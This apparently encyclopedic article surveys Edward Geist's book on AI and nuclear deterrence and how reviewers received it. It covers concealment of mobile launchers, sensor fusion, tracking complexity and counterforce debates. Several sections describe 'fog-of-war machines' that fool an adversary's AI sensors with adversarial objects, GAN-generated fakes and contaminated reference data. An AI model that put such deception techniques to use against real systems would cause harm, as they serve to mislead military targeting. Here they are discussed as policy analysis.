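# Reception and critiques of Edward Geist's Deterrence under Uncertainty

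## What the book argues

Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Oxford University Press, 2023) is a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect nuclear strategy. Geist is a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had earlier written a history of civil defence in the United States and the Soviet Union. He wrote the book in response to a common worry among nuclear analysts that AI, using data from ever more sensors, will let an attacker find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Geist argues that AI is more likely to help states hide and deceive. He still thinks AI could have a very large effect on deterrence, even if it never puts retaliatory forces at risk.

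### Why nuclear powers hide their weapons

A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a *second-strike capability*. As long as two enemies both have one, neither can expect to gain by attacking first. To change that, a state would need to carry out a *counterforce strike*, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, so thorough that the enemy could not retaliate. Strategists call this a *disarming first strike*, or sometimes a "splendid" one. Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the attacker would have to pinpoint every enemy weapon, including the submarines at sea and the mobile launchers on land. *Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear power feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis, and it depends heavily on how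 unachievable a disarming strike appears.

Missiles in fixed silos do little to make a first strike look hopeless, because the enemy knows where they are. Their owners keep them on high alert, ready to launch as the first enemy warheads go off. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, describes hidden weapons as an additional "insurance policy". In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she explains that American submarines in the deep ocean could retaliate whatever happened to the silos. Russia and China, as land powers, have relied more on mobile missiles, which Russia moves through the taiga. Concealment also lets a state manage with fewer weapons. Britain and France sized their forces at sea to get through Moscow's missile defences and never tried to match the Russian arsenal.

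### The fear that AI will expose them

Gottemoeller thought in 2021 that this concealment might have 20 or 25 years left. Commercial satellites already revisit the same spot several times a day, and infrared and other kinds of imaging let them work through darkness and cloud. She expects AI to sort the pictures quickly enough for a military to target what is in them. She is less sure about submarines. She had long doubted that anyone could make the seas transparent, and quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to pick up very faint signals, only made her wonder whether it might be possible. If concealment does fail, states will face the same pressure with mobile missiles and submarines as with silos, to use the weapons before losing them. She allows that vulnerability might even be stabilizing once every power shared it equally, though some states would probably be more exposed than others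 before then.

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, puts more weight on how sensors combine. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), he calls Cold War reconnaissance "low touch" because satellites passed over only occasionally and agents seldom reported. In "high touch" reconnaissance, many different sensors, including drone video, mobile-phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers, check the same target repeatedly. Bracken does not expect any one of these to deliver the breakthrough. AI would direct them all, identify targets in their data and pass them to hypersonic missiles or other weapons. If a massive cyber attack is added, he writes, "a plausible first-strike threat is returning". He also warns that sending all of a country's mobile missiles out of their bases at once, which no country has ever done, might in a crisis provoke the attack it was meant to guard against.

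### An old hope, and why computers cannot fulfil it

Geist takes up both writers, according to Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security who reviewed the book. Geist treats their fear as the latest form of a long-standing military hope for complete, "splendid" *situational awareness*, a commander's knowledge of where everything of military importance is. In a 2025 Insight Turkey review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Çise Karadeniz follows Geist's history of the idea from the 1950s to the 1991 Gulf War. The history starts with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of radars and computers for defending North America against Soviet bombers.

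That war strengthened the hope. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after about 100 hours of ground fighting, with few casualties of its own, and many officers credited precision weapons and the sensors and networks behind them. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, cites two later predictions. General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, said in 1996 that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "target anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Admiral William Owens expected American commanders to see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". According to Karadeniz, Geist replies that even as sensors got much better, adversaries kept escaping detection by moving around and by exploiting clutter and ambiguity.

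He calls this a "straightforward implication of theoretical computer science" rather than a result of immature technology. Lin finds two separate arguments behind the phrase, one of which concerns bad information. The enemy may have planted a report of troop movements, a sensor may be faulty, and commanders often don't know what information they are missing. To decide which reports to discount, an analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is up to. The analyst can't get that theory from the data, because any data relevant to it would be just as suspect.

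Geist's other argument is that complete battlefield awareness is *computationally intractable*, meaning that as the problem grows, its hardest cases need more computing time than could ever be available. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Further readings rule some of them out, but the computer has to reconcile each new reading with all the others, and Geist holds that this work grows faster than any supply of computers. In a December 2023 interview with Scott Simon of NPR, the American public radio network, he said more briefly that nobody can "make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer". KBIA, a Missouri station, carries the transcript under the title *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...*.

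In practice, the problem is one of tracking. A system that hunts mobile launchers has to take in reports from radar satellites, drone cameras and even selfies on social media, work out which reports concern the same vehicle, and estimate where each vehicle is going. Geist and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal (2019) described the difficulty in *Military Deception*, a magazine article they wrote while Geist was preparing the book. According to the article, existing systems work fairly well where there is little noise and clutter but degrade quickly where there is more. Their designers have to settle for approximations, which are sometimes wrong, and an enemy who understands the approximations can try to trigger the errors. The first of the book's three technical appendices, "The Mathematics of Tracking", gives the calculations by which a tracker turns uncertain sensor reports into an estimated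 position.

### Fog-of-war machines

Geist's most distinctive idea is that, because software that finds things is so open to error, a defender can build software to cause the errors. He calls this a *fog-of-war machine*, an AI-driven system that deceives an enemy's sensors, computers and analysts. Karadeniz lists some of the components Geist has in mind, such as faked radio intercepts, doctored images, physical objects that trick an image classifier, and false data that reaches the enemy's systems in real time. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (Opinio Juris, 2026) adds fake radar, acoustic and thermal signatures, and points out that much of this material is meant for other machines and need never be seen by a human.

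The 2019 article explains how a generative adversarial network could make such fakes. One program produces fakes and a second tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. The method first became known for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but it could also produce sensor readings of nonexistent missile launchers. Geist and Blumenthal were at least as interested in images that look at first like an ordinary scene but contain nothing recognizable. A defending military might arrange decoys, fake signals and real equipment so that a satellite's data made no sense to either computers or analysts. Software for detecting fakes may not help much, because it needs genuine examples for comparison, and the defender can contaminate those examples by slipping fakes into its own real radio traffic.

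Geist argues that AI favours the hider, even though both sides can buy it, because the hider knows the truth about its own forces. It can study its own launchers, model how they look to an enemy, and test disguises on that model before a war. The finder has to learn from the little that the hider lets slip. Lin adds that defenders have always responded when a new sensor exposed them. Bomber crews, for example, responded to radar by flying low, jamming it and dropping strips of reflective chaff. Bracken is closer to Geist here than the contrast between them suggests, since he too describes hunting and hiding as systems that evolve together.

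In the film *WarGames* (1983), a military computer called WOPR fills the screens of an American command centre with a simulated Soviet attack. Geist named his chapter "Recipe for a WOPR" after the machine, and he uses "Anti-WOPR" for the opposite project of keeping the enemy's computer from ever getting a clear picture. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes one such effort already under way, in which Chinese troops are learning to alter how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed junk data to an opponent's AI. At least one nuclear power therefore takes the idea seriously, though it is much harder to know from outside whether the tricks would work against a capable enemy.

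### An example with launchers and decoys

A small calculation shows how hiding can keep pace with finding. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Geist.

A state has 100 mobile launchers and 400 decoys. An attacker's detector flags 90% of the launchers and 50% of the decoys. Of the 290 flagged objects, 90, or 31%, are real, and 10 launchers go unflagged. The attacker then builds a better detector that still flags 90% of the launchers but only 10% of the decoys, which raises the share of flagged objects that are real to 69%. The state responds by increasing its decoys to 1,600, and the share falls to 36%.

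| Case | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flagged objects that are real | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, 400 decoys | 90 | 200 | 31% | 10 |
| Better detector, 400 decoys | 90 | 40 | 69% | 10 |
| Better detector, 1,600 decoys | 90 | 160 | 36% | 10 |

The attacker's difficulty depends on the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of decoys. A detector with a fifth of the false-alarm rate gains the attacker nothing if the defender puts out five times as many decoys, so much depends on whether decoys cost less than better sensors. But an attacker with enough warheads could fire at everything flagged, including decoys. The last column probably matters more for deterrence, because ten launchers survive in every case, and ten nuclear missiles may be enough for a devastating reply. To catch those launchers, the attacker would have to make the detector less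 selective, which would also flag more decoys.

Bracken's combined sensors could change this result. Suppose the attacker has two of the better detectors, faces 400 decoys and treats an object as a target if either detector flags it. If the detectors' errors are independent, they catch 99 of the 100 launchers but also flag 76 decoys. If the same decoys fool both detectors and the same launchers escape both, the second detector adds nothing. A good fog-of-war machine would therefore have to produce fakes whose radar echo, heat and radio traffic are consistent with one another, and hide real launchers from every kind of sensor at once, which is much harder than making decoys from painted plywood.

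Geist's second appendix, "A Bayesian Perspective on Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception", deals broadly with how much an observation should change a searcher's belief about what is there when someone may have staged what the searcher sees.

### The deception-dominant world

If states build such machines in earnest, Geist expects a *deception-dominant world*, a strategic environment in which hiding and misleading are easier than finding. States would then "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness" (quoted by Karadeniz). One of his methods is engineered multistability. The term comes from cognitive science, where it covers images that can be seen in two ways, such as the line drawing of a cube. A state would arrange its forces so that each sensor reading fit several explanations and the enemy could not settle on any of them.

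This is partly good news for defenders, because an attacker who cannot trust its target list has less reason to try a disarming first strike. Geist and Blumenthal were more guarded in 2019, arguing that deception helps attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others, and that it does not protect against the strikes that do land. They worried most that countries would no longer be able to tell which side had the advantage. They expected "a more jittery world", in which a state knows that its rival is hiding something but cannot find out what. Even honest attempts at openness would be less convincing, because an inspector could never rule out that the host had staged the whole display.

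Geist also wants to revise the theory of deterrence accordingly. In the usual account, a state deters its adversary by making an attack look too harmful to the attacker or unlikely to succeed. Under what Geist calls reconstructivism, as Karadeniz summarizes it, a state instead tries to change the values and assumptions with which its adversary interprets events. The third appendix, "A Rudimentary Model of Ontological Confrontation", gives a simple formal model of conflict at that level. In computer science, an ontology is the set of categories with which a person or program describes the world.

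### Winnable wars and tempered optimism

*Deterrence under Uncertainty* states that "some nuclear wars are potentially winnable". Simon told Geist on NPR that this half-sentence alarmed him more than any other in the book. Geist replied that such a war is winnable only against an adversary "that is willing to let you win". His example was a president who mistakes a real nuclear attack for a false alarm and does not retaliate until it is too late. If there were no retaliation at all, the attacker might be left with enough of the world to dominate it.

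The condition is hard to meet, because a president who misses the moment to launch the silo missiles still has submarines at sea. The attacker wins only if the order to retaliate never goes out. But the example also shows that hiding launchers isn't enough to secure deterrence. Every launcher could survive and deterrence could still fail because the leader was deceived about whether an attack was happening. Simon asked about the reverse case, in which a skilled outsider fools the United States and Russia into thinking that each is attacking the other. Geist thought this remained "pretty difficult" for now because of how governments confirm an attack.

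Geist is more dismissive of the idea that a computer could seize the arsenal, as in *WarGames* or *The Terminator*. In a passage that appears in Vice's *The Future of Nukes Involves AI and Nobody Knows What Happens Next*, he writes that nuclear weapons and AI both draw "an astonishing degree of magical thinking" from intelligent people. He told Simon that militaries are not eager to hand decisions about the arsenal to machines. His own worry about machines starts from the work of Thomas Schelling, the economist who analysed nuclear threats as a form of bargaining in the 1960s. Schelling showed that the more rational party does not always win. A negotiator who throws away his hearing aid in view of the other side can no longer hear a counter-offer, so the other side has to give way. Geist fears that AI might be better than people at this kind of coercion, more through ruthlessness than intelligence.

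The concluding chapter is nonetheless titled "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism". When Simon asked what that meant, Geist said that unjustified pessimism helps nobody and that governments should hedge sensibly against the dangers they can foresee. He also wanted policies robust enough to cope with threats that nobody yet takes seriously.

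## What reviewers praised and criticised

The few reviews of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* are favourable. Lin reviewed it in the January/February 2025 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, an American group that promotes limits on weapons. Karadeniz, of Istanbul University, reviewed it in the Spring 2025 issue of *Insight Turkey*, a Turkish journal of international affairs. Simon Ings, a British novelist and science writer, reviewed it for *New Scientist*, and Brock Sargent reviewed it for H-Net Reviews, part of an online network of scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

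The reviews by Ings and Sargent are harder to assess than the other two. The publisher uses a few of their sentences to promote the book, and Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, reprints them with the 2025 paperback. The publisher would probably have left out any reservations. The sentences from Ings contain little judgment. He calls Geist "steeped in the history and craft of deception" and otherwise summarizes the argument.

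### Computer science for strategists

Lin, the most enthusiastic of the four reviewers, calls the book "required reading for every strategic analyst" and finds it learned, well written and even funny. Lin recommends it mainly because, as far as Lin can tell, nobody else outside science and engineering has used theoretical computer science to work out what new information technology can do for battlefield awareness.

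Strategists know Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Lin thinks this makes it tempting to assume that computers will eventually be fast enough for anything. (Lin adds in a note that the cost of a transistor began to level off around 2012.) Strategists are much less familiar with how quickly the amount of computation can grow with the amount of data, which Lin considers just as important for them to know.

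Lin is writing mostly for American defence planners. From the 1970s the Pentagon pursued the Second Offset, an effort to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces with better technology, including sensors and precision weapons. Lin describes current plans for military AI as a Third Offset, which would add AI to the same kinds of systems. Some senior officers also want to join the command systems for conventional and nuclear forces. If that happens, overconfidence about what sensors can detect in a conventional war could easily spread to nuclear planning.

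Lin says only that the book "appears to be" the first of its kind, which is hard to check. Geist and Blumenthal had published part of the argument in 2019, when they explained that tracking software relies on approximations an enemy can exploit. Lin also adds two technical qualifications, about worst cases and approximate answers, which could weaken Geist's thesis more than any of Karadeniz's objections.

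Lin also credits Geist with recognising that defenders adapt, a point most analyses of AI and strategic stability omit. People who warn about vulnerable forces tend to assume that the attacker's sensors will improve while the defender carries on as before. Lin finds it "absurd" to expect a nuclear power not to respond. When missile defences threatened ballistic missiles, for example, nuclear powers put several independently aimed warheads on each missile and added devices to confuse the defences. Lin expects a similar response if mobile launchers and submarines become easier to detect.

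This is a useful correction, though it applies less to Bracken, whom Lin counts among the worried analysts. The historical examples show that defenders respond, but a response can come too late, and defenders must first know that they are exposed. A side that can find its opponent's forces has every reason to keep that secret. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed. The Soviet navy seems to have grasped how noisy its submarines were only after John Walker, an American sailor, began selling it secrets in the late 1960s.

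### Whether the book is accessible

Sargent writes that Geist makes complex concepts "accessible to the average reader" and leaves the more detailed explanations for the appendices. Lin calls the book "short if densely argued". Both descriptions could easily be true of a book that explains unfamiliar ideas in plain language and moves through them quickly.

Geist, for example, explains computational complexity with an analogy that Lin retells, in which someone seeks approval from a bureaucracy with Kafkaesque rules about who must sign which forms. The more information the forms require, the longer they take to review. Sometimes an administrator cannot sign one form until the applicant has filled in another, and in the worst case the applicant must already have the approval to get it. Lin says that without this circular requirement the process might still take centuries, even if the clerks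 skipped lunch and worked overtime.

Readers can follow the story without mathematics, but they still have to connect it to the military problem, in which each new sensor report adds to the checking, just as each new requirement on a form does. One Goodreads reader wrote in June 2024 that many of the technical parts "went over my head", but found the book thoughtful and nuanced.

### What Karadeniz found missing

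Karadeniz calls the book "a seminal work", but is more interested than Lin in its new vocabulary for deterrence, and counts fog-of-war machines among Geist's "most inventive contributions". Karadeniz places Geist in a line that runs from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote about fog and friction in war, through Schelling to cybernetics and information theory, and notes that Geist prefers mapping what strategists cannot know to building predictive models.

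Karadeniz writes that Geist gives limited attention to non-Western perspectives and leaves the consequences of AI for deterrence in regions such as South Asia and the Middle East "underexplored". Karadeniz also criticises Geist for making no specific recommendations for crisis management, arms control or building international norms.

The first complaint is fair, judged by the book's declared scope. In its summary, Oxford promises "a practitioner's perspective" on how AI and similar technologies might change the role of nuclear weapons in world politics, and does not limit this to the West. But the omission matters more for some of Geist's arguments than for others. If a computer cannot reconcile its sensor reports in time, it does not matter whose launchers it is looking for. Reconstructivism, however, works only if a state knows how its adversary thinks. Geist is well equipped to write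 about Russia, since Russian defence policy is one of his main research interests, but the gap is probably more serious for China, India and Pakistan.

It is also unclear how well the countermeasures that Lin finds so convincing would work in South Asia. Lin explains them with a "Nation A" that hunts and a "Nation B" that hides, as if any two nuclear powers could fill the roles, but the size of the hiding state's arsenal makes a large difference. In the invented example with 100 launchers, a detector that catches 90% of them misses ten. Against a state with 20 launchers, it would miss two on average. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance of catching every launcher is about 12% with 20 launchers and about 1 in 38,000 with 100. A 12% chance is still a terrible gamble for the attacker, but it isn't negligible. The smaller state may also have less money for decoys, though its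 likely enemy may have fewer satellites. General theory isn't enough to determine which of these effects would be larger between India and Pakistan.

The Middle East would also have suited Geist's subject because Israel, the region's only nuclear-armed state, has decades of experience in keeping adversaries uncertain. It has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. A general study can miss regional questions such as whether AI would make that policy easier or harder to keep up.

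Karadeniz explains all the omissions by saying that Geist wanted "to inspire strategic creativity rather than prescribe ideology". This is generous, and it doesn't really explain the first two, because a chapter on India and Pakistan would not have prescribed anything. It better explains the lack of recommendations. According to the publisher's description, Geist evaluates how AI could make nuclear war winnable and whether that is likely, and he can answer both questions without recommending policies.

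Even so, the third complaint is probably the strongest. Practitioners expect advice from a book that offers a practitioner's perspective, and "ideology" is an odd word for, say, a proposal about inspections. Geist's own work makes such a proposal more urgent, because if AI makes inspections as unconvincing as he and Blumenthal feared, arms-control negotiators need another way to check that a state is keeping its promises. The advice Geist gave on NPR, to hedge sensibly and make policy robust, is too general to help them.

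### Disagreement about stability

Reviewers drew different conclusions from the book about the risk of war. Lin found it reassuring, taking it to mean that attackers will struggle to compute where everything is, defenders will keep adapting, and retaliatory forces will probably survive. Ings writes that Geist foresees a world that "favours neither side" but rewards those who set out to confuse. That is less comforting, because an attacker can do the same.

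Karadeniz emphasises the danger most, writing that the new technologies may not only fail to clarify the strategic environment but "actively increase its instability". Karadeniz does not discuss the "tempered optimism" in the title of Geist's last chapter. Karadeniz infers from Geist's conclusion that uncertainty is a permanent feature of strategy and that states should stop hoping for a technology to remove it.

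Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the problem. Lin is mainly concerned with whether nuclear forces can be found, but strategic stability also depends on what governments believe about that. A state whose launchers are completely hidden from a rival doesn't know that they are, because it cannot see inside the rival's computers. A false report that the rival has a much better tracking system could therefore put the state under the same pressure to fire first as a real breakthrough would. Deception might make such reports more common, since a rival could benefit from exaggerating what its sensors can do.

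Geist seems to see both reassurance and danger in AI-enabled deception. In the NPR interview, which KBIA carries, he called AI's growing usefulness for deception "the key development that we should be concerned about", but a few minutes later he said that people should take the risks seriously without descending into "utter fatalism". His optimism therefore looks more like a case for preparing than a forecast that a deception-dominant world will be calm. Karadeniz is right that Geist sees new dangers in such a world, but the review does not indicate that Geist ends on a hopeful note. Lin, by contrast, says almost nothing about how deception could go wrong.

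### Interviews and missing specialists

Geist's ideas also reached people who don't read academic books on nuclear strategy. NPR broadcast its interview with him on 9 December 2023, less than two weeks after publication. Vice featured him in a podcast episode and summed up the theme in its introduction as "we don't know nearly enough". Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, hosted him in April 2025 on a podcast for the national-security magazine War on the Rocks. In *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Panda (2025) says they discussed what computers cannot do, the trouble AI systems have with military deception, and what a deception-dominant world might look like.

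These interviews show interest in the book but are little evidence of whether Geist is right, since their purpose was to let him explain himself. Simon did challenge him on NPR over the claim that some nuclear wars are winnable, quoting John F. Kennedy's warning that "even the fruits of victory would be ashes in our mouths", but he did not go into the reasoning behind the claim. The general readership seems to have been small. The Goodreads page with the June 2024 comment had only six ratings.

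The specialist journals *International Affairs*, *Survival*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, the *Nonproliferation Review* and *Foreign Affairs* do not seem to have reviewed the book. This is not a sign of disapproval, because journals have room to review only a fraction of what academic presses publish. But an editor at one of them might well have asked a nuclear strategist who disagreed with Geist to write the review. None of the four known reviewers is among the analysts whose fears he set out to answer.

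Lin is the best placed of the four to judge the technical argument. Lin edited Stanford University's 2023 review of emerging technologies and published an article in 2025 on the costs and benefits of AI in nuclear weapons systems, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) cites alongside Geist's book. Lin's approval makes an elementary error in the computer science unlikely. But it is one reader's opinion, and a magazine review of a few pages has no room to check whether theorems about the hardest cases apply to the launchers and submarines that a real attacker would have to find.

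## Does the argument from computer science hold?

Geist is right that no computer can guarantee complete knowledge of a battlefield. But an attacker planning a disarming first strike only needs to find a limited number of vehicles and submarines, and the theorems behind Geist's argument do not rule that out. Lin treats false data and computing time as independent problems. Of the two, false data probably gives hidden weapons more protection.

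### When the data may be false

The argument that data cannot reveal which data to distrust needs no theorem about computers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows when more readings are no help:

odds after a reading = odds before × (chance of that reading from a launcher ÷ chance of it from a decoy)

In the invented force of 100 launchers and 400 decoys, the odds that a given object is real start at 1 to 4. If the decoys imitate launchers perfectly, the ratio in brackets is 1, and even ten thousand readings leave the odds unchanged. But if a launcher is 1.5 times as likely as a decoy to produce a given reading, and the errors in successive readings are independent, ten such readings multiply the odds by about 58. The attacker can then be 94% sure that the object is real.

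So more data helps a great deal against careless decoys and is useless only against a perfect deception, or one whose flaws no sensor picks up. But the attacker has to know that the ratio is 1.5, and it would have to learn this from examples that the defender may have contaminated. Geist and Blumenthal similarly write that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI.

As armies rely more on data, defenders have more data to corrupt. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) describes war as increasingly a fight with a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy".

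### Matching objects between scans

The problem of computing time is easiest to see in tracking. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Geist. A satellite photographs ten identical trucks twice, some minutes apart. The first truck could be any of the ten in the second picture, the next any of the remaining nine, and so on, which gives 3,628,800 ways to match the two pictures. A third picture multiplies that number by 3,628,800, to about 13 trillion.

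A large number of possibilities does not prove that a problem is hard. With two scans, a computer can find the best overall match without checking every possibility. Given a score for how plausible each pairing is, a standard algorithm does this in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of objects.

| Objects | Ways to match two scans | Ways to match three scans | Cube of the number of objects |
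|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 | 125 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 13 trillion | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.9 × 10³⁶ | 8,000 |

A third scan makes the problem harder when the score depends on all three sightings together. A truck driving north at a steady speed will probably keep driving north, and a program needs three positions to judge whether it did. If the program scored each pair of successive scans separately, it could solve two easy problems one after the other. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018), a survey, reports that the general problem of matching across three or more scans is NP-hard.

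An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Small cases, such as ten trucks in three scans, can still be easy for a modern computer to solve.

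Engineers build working trackers anyway. *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation (Extended Version)* (2023) describes how to relax the hard problem into a series of easy two-way matchings. In *Multi-Scan Multi-Sensor Multi-Object State Estimation*, Moratuwage, Vo and colleagues (2022) sample plausible matches at random instead of comparing them all, and the method worked on simulated data. According to the NATO lecture notes *Fundamentals and Advances in Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking*, designers generally limit the computation by considering only a short stretch of time and neglecting targets that no sensor has detected. Neglecting those targets is sensible for many purposes, but in a disarming strike they could survive and retaliate.

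### Reasoning from uncertain evidence

Lin does not name the theorems behind Geist's argument. In the NPR interview that KBIA carries, Geist says that AI researchers have spent more than 60 years trying to make computers reason better under uncertainty and have found the task intractable. That sounds more like two theorems about Bayesian networks than like the tracking result, though Geist names neither theorem.

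A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts influence which. In a network for finding missiles, a launcher in a forest might influence both a heat reading and local radio traffic. A nearby military exercise might also influence the radio traffic. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard as well, even if the method only has to guarantee an error of less than 0.5. A program that answered "50%" to every question would never be wrong by more than 0.5. If P ≠ NP, therefore, no fast method can promise to beat that program on every network. (For methods that use random numbers, the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption.)

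Both theorems cover every possible network, including very strange ones. Exact calculation is fast when no more than one path connects any two facts in the diagram. Dagum and Luby published a fast approximate method in 1997 for networks that contain no probabilities very close to zero. A network for hunting launchers would probably meet neither condition, because the same weather affects several sensors and because some things are impossible, such as one truck being in two places at once. But that would not make the network intractable. The theorems do not show how long a computer would need for the networks that an attacker would actually use.

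### Worst cases and approximate answers

Lin raises two qualifications that considerably weaken the argument about computing time. Lin points out that intractability holds only for the "worst possible" battlefield, and that a system might perform acceptably on many others. The designer must then be able to say safely that the commander will never face a worst case. Lin thinks knowledge of the particular problem can help justify that claim.

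Geography is one source of such knowledge. If launchers travel at 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite images them every 15 minutes, none can move more than 10 kilometres between scans. When all ten are more than 20 kilometres apart, only one of the 3,628,800 matches is physically possible.

A defender can try to recreate the hard cases, for example by sending launchers and decoys through the same crossroads or tunnel. Lin does not consider this reply, but it follows from the idea of a fog-of-war machine. It is unclear how well this would work. Cryptographers build problems that they expect to be hard in almost every case, but they can choose their numbers freely, whereas a missile regiment has to use roads. Crowding is also risky, because one warhead might hit every launcher in a tunnel. If ten launchers leave the tunnel in an unknown order, they are hard to tell apart, but an attacker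 who means to destroy all ten doesn't need to tell them apart. Confusion about identity protects launchers mainly when there are more decoys than the attacker has spare warheads.

Lin's other qualification is that a commander may not need the best answer. An approximation algorithm can often find a nearly optimal one with far less computing, and guarantee that it lies within a certain factor of the best, called the approximation ratio. With a ratio of 2, a quantity to be maximized reaches at least half its best possible value, and one to be minimized is at most twice its best. Lin warns that the guarantee fails if the simplifying assumptions behind it are wrong. If the designers understand the problem well enough to choose good assumptions, Lin considers the system "again a win for the commander".

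Geist had partly answered this before the book appeared, when he and Blumenthal argued that an enemy could exploit the approximations. They also mention analysts who consider the usual methods of combining sensor reports unsound. An unsound method might identify the wrong target even with good data and perfect programming. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no fast method for Bayesian networks in general can have a useful guarantee of accuracy.

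Another difficulty, which Lin does not raise, is that an approximation ratio limits how far the total score falls short of the best possible score, but an attacker wants to know how many launchers the answer misses. A set of tracks could score 99% of the maximum and still misplace the one launcher that destroys a capital. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists about deterrence think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attack carries a small risk of retaliation. If they are right, approximate answers are good enough for most military purposes but not for destroying a nuclear arsenal.

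### The case that concealment is failing

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best case against Geist's conclusion, and their case does not depend on complete awareness. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that technology is eroding the ability of nuclear arsenals to survive a first strike. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening, such as putting them in concrete silos, and by concealment. In a summary for the American Physical Society, Lieber writes that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that a "revolution in remote sensing" has undercut concealment.

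Lieber and Press are comparing the present with the past, and protecting an arsenal can have become much harder even if no attacker will ever see everything. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they also argued that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war would be much harder than most analysts believe. They reworked the 2017 article as a chapter of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). Their later work includes *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), an NSI talk on American forces in a world with three major nuclear powers.

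The theorems have little bearing on Lieber and Press's argument. Silos do not move, so an attacker needs accuracy to destroy them but does not need to track them. For mobile weapons, the argument requires sensors to improve faster than concealment, which depends more on engineering and money than on complexity theory.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for applying their judgment to American missile submarines. This is a serious gap in Lieber and Press's argument, but the objection does not cover states that rely on mobile launchers or have noisier submarines.

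In 2026 a blogger called pimpale extended the counterforce case to AI in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. If an attack came without warning, nearly all of their nuclear forces would therefore be at known locations, except for a few submarines at sea, and the difficulty of tracking moving launchers would not protect the parked ones.

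Under this plan, the attacker would need thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and perhaps 100,000 in space to stop whatever survived. pimpale counts 44 in the current American system, but expects AI to cut the cost of such projects enormously by automating research and engineering, and thinks a country with a big enough lead could be ready in two to five years. pimpale concedes that an alerted defender could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but predicts that the attacker's better AI would overcome them faster than the defender could adapt. That prediction is the weakest part of the case, since digging a tunnel takes no AI and the attacker would still have to build and launch its satellites.

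### What sensors can find

The physical evidence is more useful than the theorems for judging this dispute, and most of it still favours the hider. Much of the best public analysis is in Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once for less than 1% of the year.

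Radar works at night and through cloud, and it has become cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites for following mobile launchers would cost $33–46 billion, before operating costs. The system would have imaged a given area at most 40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each one surveys about a hundredth as much ground as one of the planned American satellites, so the saving for the same coverage is smaller than the difference in price. Even so, Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

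The attacker would still have to distinguish launchers from other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Because the real weapon imitates harmless traffic, the defender gets hundreds of thousands of decoys without building any. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that software which mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Their figure implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, so an attacker who could confine the search to the roads around known garrisons would face far fewer false targets.

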